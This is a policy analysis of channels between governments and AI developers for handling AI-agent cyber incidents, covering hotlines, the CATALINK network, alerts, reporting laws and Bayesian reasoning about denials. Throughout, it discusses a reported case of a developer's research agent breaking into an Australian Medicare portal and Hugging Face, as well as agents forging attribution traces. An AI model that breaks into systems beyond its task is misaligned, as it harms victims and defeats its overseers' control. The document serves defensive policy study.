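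The agreement is meant to reduce doubt about whether anyone intended a machine's actions. Nobody would have to inspect software, because other navies can see how a vessel behaves.

The main objection is that states break such rules when keeping them puts them at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare expected submarines to surface before they attacked merchant ships. Surfacing exposed them to fire, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. CNAS replies that these agreements are at least something to build on, and that the best rules are those each side has its own reasons to keep. For instance, if every country's autonomous ships fired only when fired upon, no country would gain by shooting first.

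Others have since extended the idea to computer networks, where this reply is less convincing. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

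A government could use Jiang's hotline to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last answer is useful because it is often the only honest one, as it would have been for the US government on the day of the Medicare break-in.

Rules for networks are much harder to police than rules for ships. A victim can't see whether a person approved an intrusion, so a state could let its AI agents attack at will and claim that an officer had signed off each time. Sisson's rule would still remove an excuse, because a government that had promised to keep humans in charge of such attacks could not blame a runaway agent without admitting that it had broken its promise. Lawfare similarly argues that lying is easier when no rules give other states the language for "naming and shaming".

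Few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. At the workshop that followed, one participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, which could build on the US–China talks on maritime incidents. This version is probably the most realistic, because the two navies still hold those talks.

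### A line for when other lines fail

CATALINK is a proposed text-message network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology launched the project in 2019 with support from the German and Swiss governments, and Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) set out its main parts. Some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct line, and no hotline connects more than two of them. An attacker might also be able to cut or jam the existing lines.

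A leader would type a message into a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route, and a mesh network would pass the message between nodes, avoiding any that had failed. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the Puck to send messages "in minutes". The leaders could keep writing to each other until both had stood down their forces.

*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes an exercise the institute ran in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. Damage to undersea cables first knocked out the internet and secure military communications, and more failures followed over several turns. As communications got worse, the players found it harder to tell deception from technical failure. Some tried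 social media and public speeches instead, but the other players had little reason to trust those. Messages through intermediaries were easier to believe but could take too long.

The findings are preliminary and come from CATALINK's own promoters. The published summary does not mention any comparison with players who had a working CATALINK, so the exercise is better evidence that broken communication lines are dangerous than that CATALINK would solve the problem.

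At the same workshop, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, raised probably the strongest objection, that even the most resilient system fails if one side hesitates to respond, and that its officials need authority in advance to speak. Broken equipment was not the reason for China's refusals on the defence telephone link. Defenders of a resilient network could reply that it would at least rule out equipment failure as an explanation for silence. When North Korea stopped answering in 2023, South Korea could not tell for days whether the line was faulty. The gain would be modest, but knowing that the message had arrived would help a caller decide whether to put forces on alert.

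CATALINK suits messages between leaders, such as a promise that an alert isn't aimed at the other side, but it would be a poor way to discuss what an AI agent had done on a server. It also needs members, and it was still a blueprint in March 2026, although the European Leadership Network, which supports the project, calls it ready for evaluation by the nuclear-armed states. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that an earlier workshop recommended seeking technical feedback from Russia and China. Participants also warned that the parts of such a network might not connect without standard protocols.

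### Automatic alerts

Technical evidence needs standard formats too. Indonesia proposed a five-field message for people to fill in and read through the UN directory. Security teams already have STIX, a machine-readable format for describing an intruder's servers, files and methods. The US Department of Homeland Security began exchanging such data with companies automatically in 2016. A version for AI incidents would mainly need to add the developer, the model, the agent's assigned task, whether its access had ended, and a staffed telephone number.

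Suppose a developer's monitoring software detects that an agent has entered a server in another country. The software could stop the agent and send the server's address and the time of entry to the response teams in both countries. The receiving team's computers would confirm receipt, search their own logs for the same activity and page an analyst. People would then ask any further questions, and the two teams would close the case once they agreed that the access had ended and the flaw was fixed. This would save time mostly at the start, because the alert would not sit unread in an inbox as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

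Automating replies is much riskier than automating alerts. The recipient can check the event an alert reports, and the sender can withdraw the alert if it is wrong, but a reply about responsibility commits a government. A computer programmed to answer "this wasn't us" would also give that answer whether or not it was true, so the recipient would learn nothing from it.

An automatic counter-measure is worse still, because the suspicious server may belong to another victim, such as a hospital whose computers the attacker has hijacked. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity by itself, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The rule of firing only when fired upon, which might prevent fights between autonomous ships, could therefore start one between networks. Computers can safely confirm that a message has arrived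 or block traffic at the edge of their own network, but a person should approve any action inside another country's systems.

The strongest objection to automatic alerts is that there would be too many. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a million, which would produce ten false alerts a day. If a real break-in happened once a month, the real alert would arrive among about 300 false ones, and small response teams already struggle with the messages they get. Somebody at the developer would have to check each case before an alert was sent abroad. This would take some time, but much less than the weeks OpenAI took.

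### What companies must report

A government can share only what it knows, so most of these designs depend on developers reporting incidents. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three American laws that require such reporting. The table adds the EU's rule for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
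| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| California | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
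| Illinois | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Signed in July 2026 |

The AI Act separately gives makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run electricity networks, two to fifteen days to report an incident. In all three American states, developers have 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

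New York's deadline for reporting incidents became final on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the New York law refers to a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This test makes it harder for a company to put off reporting until it has finished investigating. Illinois followed with its own AI law on 6 July (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)).

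The American laws would probably not have covered the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. They cover "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and they define catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent hurt nobody and did little damage. If California's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report at least two weeks before it wrote to Canberra, but the report would have gone to an emergency office in California.

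The reports also contain little that a foreign victim could use. According to IRMI, New York will ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item is useful because the agent in Australia was an internal research model. But the list doesn't include the server's address or whether the access has ended. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to learn of an incident.

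A duty designed for foreign victims would require the developer to stop the agent, telephone the victim's national response team and tell its own government at the same time. If none of its agencies had ordered the intrusion, that government would say so. The developer would then answer questions and send logs until the victim was satisfied that the agent's access had ended.

The hardest objection is that the developer's government may not want the victim to know. If an American AI agent found a way into a Chinese ministry, American intelligence services might prefer to keep the flaw secret for their own use, and could also point out that a warning would help a rival fix its defences. Notifying both governments at once would make it harder for either to withhold the report, though the US government could forbid the notification in a case it considered sensitive. Warnings to allies, and to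 hospitals or utilities anywhere, would be much easier to agree on and would still cover many likely victims.

#### The proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to take incident reporting by AI companies to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what he calls a Manchester Compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Under the openness guardrail, developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to Britain's cyber security centre that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

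Burnham has not yet said what counts as an incident, what would count as quick, or whether a developer would have to tell a victim abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this month. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A separate cyber security bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it mainly covers essential services and their suppliers.

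The G20 may resist incident reporting. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all its members backed American-led principles favouring existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms. Incident reporting fits those principles better than most AI regulation does, because it concerns past events and needs no new regulator. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Members would be less likely to accept a duty to report a loss of control that had not yet hurt anyone.

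National AI institutes could help relay the reports. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others formed a network of them in November 2024, and members have since tested models together. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. Institute staff could explain to foreign colleagues what an AI agent had probably done, which a diplomat could not. But the network was set up for research and testing, without a duty officer, and China is not a member.

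### Measures between developers

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* proposed in 2023 that AI companies take some of these steps themselves. Workshop participants suggested a database of incidents affecting international security, which could focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. Companies could remove identifying details from their reports or submit them through a trusted third party. Participants also suggested a response body modelled on a CERT, joint table-top exercises, and having companies test each other's models.

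The workshop excluded cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved their own forum. Staff from OpenAI and Hugging Face contributed to the paper three years before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

In such a case, the victim's security team would call the other company's duty officer, who would stop the agent and send its logs. The two companies would then write up the incident for the shared database, and other developers would check whether their own agents had done the same. That last step is the main advantage over a hotline between governments, which might help resolve one incident without anyone else learning from it.

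Developers have begun to do parts of this. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two table-top exercises with AI companies in 2024 and published a playbook for sharing information voluntarily in January 2025. This work mostly dealt with attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them, such as an agent breaking into somebody else's server.

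Competitors have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents to themselves. The 2023 paper does not define what would count as an incident or explain how to verify companies' reports. It notes that developers can share safety research without revealing how they improve their models' performance, and many already do. Incident records are more sensitive than research papers, so voluntary sharing will probably work better for near misses than for the cases that foreign governments care about. Chinese developers would also have to take part. This seems possible because FIRST has had Chinese and American member teams for years, but its suspension of Huawei shows how easily politics can interfere.

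### Leaks, lies and carelessness

Messages sent through any of these channels could reveal secrets. A victim that asks about an intrusion reveals what it has noticed. A developer that warns a victim about the developer's own agent reveals where the victim's defences are weak, including to anyone else who reads the victim's email. Senders can reduce the risk by telephoning first, encrypting the details and leaving out how they detected the problem. Some risk would remain, so governments will probably stay silent about intrusions that only their most secret methods could have found.

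False alerts are also a danger. A Russian prankster fooled Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, by posing as the UN secretary-general, and in 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology published a database of hoax calls between leaders. Cryptographic signatures can largely prevent impersonation, but they don't stop a real government from lying. It might falsely report a runaway AI agent to hide a spying operation or to send the victim's technicians to the wrong server. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* adds that a third power could exploit crisis communication between two others.

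Alerts that contain checkable evidence are harder to fake, and other governments would ignore later warnings from a government caught lying. The risk of losing credibility may not deter a state that is about to start a war. A recipient should therefore respond to an alert by checking its own systems, and never lower its defences because of one.

The last worry is that an easy way to apologise makes people careless. Chinese officers suspect it has this effect on American surveillance flights, and the worry applies at least as much to AI developers, who may find it easier to send a prompt email than to build a properly sealed test environment. Reporting an incident therefore shouldn't settle who is liable for it. But if every report leads to a prosecution, companies will look less hard for incidents and take longer to admit them. Albanese's inquiry into possible criminal charges against OpenAI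 may have that effect, even if it is justified.

AI regulators could copy a compromise from American aviation. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and the protection is limited for pilots with a recent violation on their record. An AI version could waive fines for developers that warned the victim within a day or two. Developers would still be liable for the damage, and they would lose the waiver if the same thing happened again.

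## Can these channels cope with fast and ambiguous incidents?

No channel between governments is likely to produce an answer while a fast intrusion is still spreading. An answer may arrive before leaders decide how to respond, since that decision usually takes days. To help them, it has to contain more than a plain denial, which a guilty government can send as easily as an innocent one. Cyber incidents have seldom led to military escalation so far, but most of the evidence for that predates AI agents.

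### How long an answer takes

Channel delay is the time it takes the victim to detect the incident, confirm what it is, decide to call, reach the other side and get a usable answer.

Intruders can now move faster than officials can complete most of these steps. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another. For criminal break-ins, the average was 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on gangs that break in and then pass their access to partners, such as ransomware groups. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

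AI explains little of this so far. The gangs increasingly install their partners' software during the first infection, so the partners can start at once. Mandiant, whose investigations produced the figures, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. AI agents could still make intrusions faster, since they don't need to stop and read what they have found.

Suppose an intruder enters the power company's network at midnight and reaches a second computer at 12.29. The times in the table are assumptions, and fairly generous to the defenders. In the first case, officials use a directory of contacts, and the other side takes 24 hours to reply, the time OSCE and UN contacts are given to answer a simple test message. In the second, the two governments have a line staffed around the clock and an agreed notification threshold, and their duty officers can question their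 own agencies and AI companies at night.

| Step | Directory of contacts | Staffed line with agreed rules | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 hour | 1 hour | Software raises an alarm and somebody looks at it |
| Confirm | 4 hours | 4 hours | Engineers rule out a fault and trace the server |
| Decide to call | 6 hours | 1 hour | The company tells the government, and officials get approval |
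| Reach the other side | 2 hours | 15 minutes | Officials find the contact, then write and translate the message |
| Get a usable answer | 24 hours | 6 hours | The recipient asks its agencies and companies |
| Total | 37 hours | 12 hours 15 minutes | |

Even the better arrangement takes about 25 times as long as the intruder needed to reach the second computer. Reaching the other side faster accounts for only 1 hour and 45 minutes of the time saved, so a government that only bought new communications equipment would cut the total by about 5 per cent. The threshold saves five hours because officials no longer have to debate whether the incident warrants a call. The remaining 18 hours of savings depend on how quickly the recipient can find out what its own agencies and companies have been doing.

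Neither arrangement speeds up detection, and one hour is an optimistic estimate of how long detection takes. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. If detection takes 14 days, the better line would reduce the total only from about 15½ days to 14½.

A channel can speed up detection if the other side sends the warning. According to Kutscher, organisations first found evidence of the problem themselves in 52 per cent of cases. In the rest, they learned of it from somebody else, sometimes presumably the attacker. A developer that warns a victim about the developer's own agent can save weeks, far more than any improvement to the telephone line would.

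Victims that detect an intrusion late also lose evidence. Kutscher notes that logs are kept for 90 days as standard, which is shorter than the median espionage intrusion. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government 83 days after its agent's break-in. A victim that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had one week left to check the company's account against them.

### The time leaders take to decide

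One objection to this calculation is that the power company's engineers, who can disconnect a computer without asking a foreign government, are the ones who have to keep up with the intruder. Diplomats only need to get an answer before their own leaders retaliate, and leaders have usually been slow to do that. After NotPetya, the United States and Britain took almost eight months just to blame Russia in public. An answer after 37 hours is soon enough if ministers plan to decide in three days.

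This is mostly right for peacetime incidents. It is much less convincing in a military crisis, when the power company's government has a few hours to decide whether to put its forces on alert. Under the assumptions in the table, that government would have to decide without an answer even with the better line.

An attacker may also want the victim to wait. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a 21 July 2026 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. It later targeted cargo-scheduling software, including the data people use to make decisions. The attacks were meant to gain time while American leaders worked out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing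 for war or already attacking.

The exercise was a simple contest over ten types of target, and the agent's behaviour reflects what its designers taught it about China. But delay is a plausible aim for an attacker, and that changes the value of a hotline. A government that holds back its ships while it waits for Beijing's reply would be giving the attacker the delay it wants. It could keep mobilising while it waits, but Beijing might then take the mobilisation, rather than the question, as the government's real response.

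Automation leaves no time for a political decision. If defensive software can disable a foreign server within minutes, a reply twelve hours later can only help explain what has already happened. No channel between officials can be fast enough for this, so the government has to slow its own system to give whoever approves action abroad time to ask the other government first.

Leaders may be tempted to do the opposite. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes war games in which some teams learned that an enemy could hack their nuclear command system. To make sure they could still retaliate, many planned to automate the launch of nuclear weapons or let junior commanders decide. One team authorised commanders to launch after a successful attack on the command system, even without a nuclear attack. Under such orders, a misdirected AI agent could start a nuclear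 war before officials had worked out whom to call.

### What a denial is worth

A state gives up nothing by sending the message "This wasn't us", and game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Schneider's slides for the research company NSI (2018) list cheap talk among the reasons why cyber operations themselves had not worked as signals in war games, along with the target's difficulty in linking an action to its effect. A victim may therefore learn very little about the other side's intentions from either the attack or the denial.

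Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose the victim starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate and a 50 per cent chance that it was an accident, such as a developer's model going beyond its instructions. How far a message should change that estimate depends on how often the other government would send it in each case. If that government would deny the attack equally often in both cases, whether always or nine times in ten, its denial leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

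Now suppose the government backs its denial by handing over the AI agent's logs and shutting the agent down, and the victim sees the traffic stop. Assume that governments would do this in 80 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. Among 100 such incidents, 50 are accidents, and 40 of those lead to a reply of this kind. The other 50 are deliberate, and 5 of those do. A victim that receives such a reply is therefore in one of 45 cases, of which 5 are deliberate:

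5 ÷ (5 + 40) ≈ 11 per cent

The reply is informative because, to send it, a guilty government would have to invent convincing records and give up its access. Its effect also depends on how suspicious the victim already is. If the victim is at war with the suspect and initially puts the chance of guilt at 90 per cent, the same reply lowers it only to 53 per cent.

Asking for logs can also hurt an innocent government. If the victim first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50 per cent and no logs arrive, its estimate rises to 82 per cent, because 45 of the 55 incidents without such a reply are deliberate. That inference is fair only if an innocent government could have obtained the logs in time. The US government could not have done so on the day of the Medicare break-in.

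The next table varies the assumptions, starting from 50 per cent each time. "Evidence" means logs and a shutdown.

| Situation | Accidents followed by evidence | Deliberate attacks followed by evidence | Chance of a deliberate attack if evidence arrives | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 80% | 10% | 11% | 82% |
| Attackers can forge logs easily | 80% | 40% | 33% | 75% |
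| Companies often have not found the incident yet | 30% | 10% | 25% | 56% |
| Both problems | 30% | 40% | 57% | 46% |

With both problems, a government that quickly sends a complete set of logs looks slightly more suspicious, because an attacker can prepare a cover story in advance, while an innocent government may first hear of the incident when the victim calls.

A victim can compare the logs with its own records, but a guilty state knows what its agent did and can supply times and addresses that match. The agent's instructions would be harder to fake, especially if a private developer holds the originals and lets outside experts examine them. Governments could agree to such an examination before an incident, using as a model the inspection of the Yinhe in a Saudi port, which the United States and China eventually agreed to.

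Attackers can also leave false evidence in the victim's network. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested AI agents that imitated known state hacking groups by following public profiles of their methods. The agents' traces matched the imitated group's profile with 55 to 80 per cent precision, and the imitation required no specialised skill. The paper concludes that such a profile no longer identifies a group, because any AI agent can reproduce it. Investigators have other evidence, such as intercepted messages and payments for servers, which an agent would not copy just by using the same methods.

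*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attribution easier or harder on balance. If AI does more of the work in an attack, the human operators leave fewer clues, and many attackers using similar models will look alike. But attackers who build their own systems may be identifiable by those systems' peculiarities, and AI can sift evidence from many sources faster than people can.

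Kenneth Payne built this kind of ambiguity into a 2026 study in which AI models played leaders in nuclear crises. Each time a model chose an action, the game had a small chance of replacing it with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident or unauthorised act. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that only the player that suffered the accident knew about it, while the opponent saw just the action. The essay concludes from the results that strategic nuclear war was twice as likely to start by accident as by a model's choice. AI models are poor stand-ins for presidents, but a real government that lost control of an AI agent would also have to prove that it had not meant to attack.

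### Whether cyber incidents escalate

All this matters less if governments rarely respond to cyberattacks with force, and several kinds of evidence suggest that they don't.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans about a hypothetical attack on critical infrastructure. Each person read one version, in which the attacker used computers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, with varying consequences. The researchers report in Good Authority, a political science site, that 42 per cent supported airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack with similar results and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. People seem to treat a cyberattack as less of a reason for war even when it kills as many. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, so a real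 one could change their minds.

Support of 42 per cent for bombing another country is also substantial. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally favoured retaliation in kind but were willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increased. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that in a smaller hypothetical crisis, about 52 per cent of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent preferred offensive escalation. Together, the surveys suggest that people favour restraint after modest damage, but much less so after mass casualties.

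Uncertainty about the attacker seems to add to the restraint. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to hypothetical attacks. Support for retaliation was lower when attribution was less certain, but the effect depended on the suspected attacker and the respondent's political party. This is somewhat reassuring for a country whose AI agent goes astray in an ally's network, but less so for China or the United States if the other is the victim.

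Public opinion is only one influence on leaders, and war games come closer to how a cabinet decides. Schneider and colleagues ran one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team governed a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers told each team, at random, that it could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, that the neighbour could hack the team's, both, or neither.

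No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, after the neighbour had invaded, 9 per cent did. All the teams that used them could hack the neighbour's system. Among teams that could do this and were not vulnerable to hacking themselves, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons. Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work. Confidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means as well.

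These results are some evidence against a warning in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020). Acton argues that in a conventional war a state might mistake espionage for a cyberattack on its nuclear deterrent, and that fear of losing its weapons could push it to use them first. The players showed little sign of that fear, but they read about the weakness on a handout, which is quite different from discovering an unknown intruder during a war. The teams also had no live opponent to call, so the games can't show whether a hotline would have helped.

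In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing websites. The United States carried out 25 of the other 35, mostly precise strikes against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack.

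An earlier count published by the Council on Foreign Relations showed even less retaliation. Seventy-eight per cent of cyber actions drew no counterstrike, two led to a more severe cyber response, and seven led to a conventional one. Cyber operations may replace force in some crises. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, floods of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike would have been.

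The database has since grown to 433 incidents up to 2020, as Maness, Valeriano and colleagues describe for the Modern War Institute. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of them. On a ten-point scale of severity, where ten means mass deaths, none scores above six, so nobody can learn from the data how a state would respond to a cyberattack that killed thousands. The researchers can count only what became public, so secret retaliation is missing too.

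### How far the older findings apply to AI agents

The rivalry data are the least reliable guide to AI incidents. They exclude crimes and incidents caused by non-state actors, so they would leave out a developer's runaway agent. All the events also predate the use of AI agents for large intrusions. States may have shown restraint in the past partly because they couldn't do more. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI agents could ease both problems. If they do, states may face more severe attacks than any in the database, and the surveys suggest that support for force would rise.

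The war games probably hold up better, since AI agents do not change how people react to fear and advantage. Their most worrying findings may become more relevant, because a government with very capable agents could be more confident that it can disable an enemy's weapons, and one that fears such agents has a stronger reason to automate its defences.

More recent exercises have put AI agents into the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions in which people played senior American officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and many of those responses were incompatible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Many players thought an effective response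 might then be nearly impossible. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

Four sessions without a comparison group can't show how often such a crisis would escalate. But they complicate the finding that uncertainty restrains people, because leaders under pressure might pick a response suited to the wrong enemy. A call to Beijing could help even without a full explanation, especially if the same agents were affecting Chinese networks and China could prove it.

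Such a call would require sharing technical details with a rival. Players in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* considered whether to keep threat intelligence within small groups of allies or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. They also wanted escalation thresholds agreed before a crisis. Both questions are much easier to settle in advance than in the six hours the officials in the first table spend deciding whether to call.

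### Which channel suits which incident

The best channel for an AI incident is usually the one that most directly reaches whoever knows what happened or can stop it. The victim may not know at first what kind of incident it faces, so it may have to try two channels at once.

| Kind of AI incident | Best channel | Why | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State operation run by AI agents | A line between leaders or security officials, such as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | They can deliver a warning with authority and order an operation to stop | A guilty government has little reason to answer honestly, and may not answer at all |
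| Criminal use | Contacts between national technical teams, followed by police cooperation | They can get servers switched off without accusing a government | Legal requests can take months, and some gangs have ties to officials |
| A developer's model acting outside its authority | A direct call from the developer to the victim's national technical team, with both governments informed | The developer has the logs and can stop the agent | The AI reporting laws do not require developers to warn foreign victims, and the developer may not know yet |
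| False intelligence produced by AI | The author of the report first, then the defence line or an embassy | The author can trace the claim, and the other side may be able to disprove it | Asking can expose intelligence sources, and a US–China defence call can take 48 hours or more to arrange |
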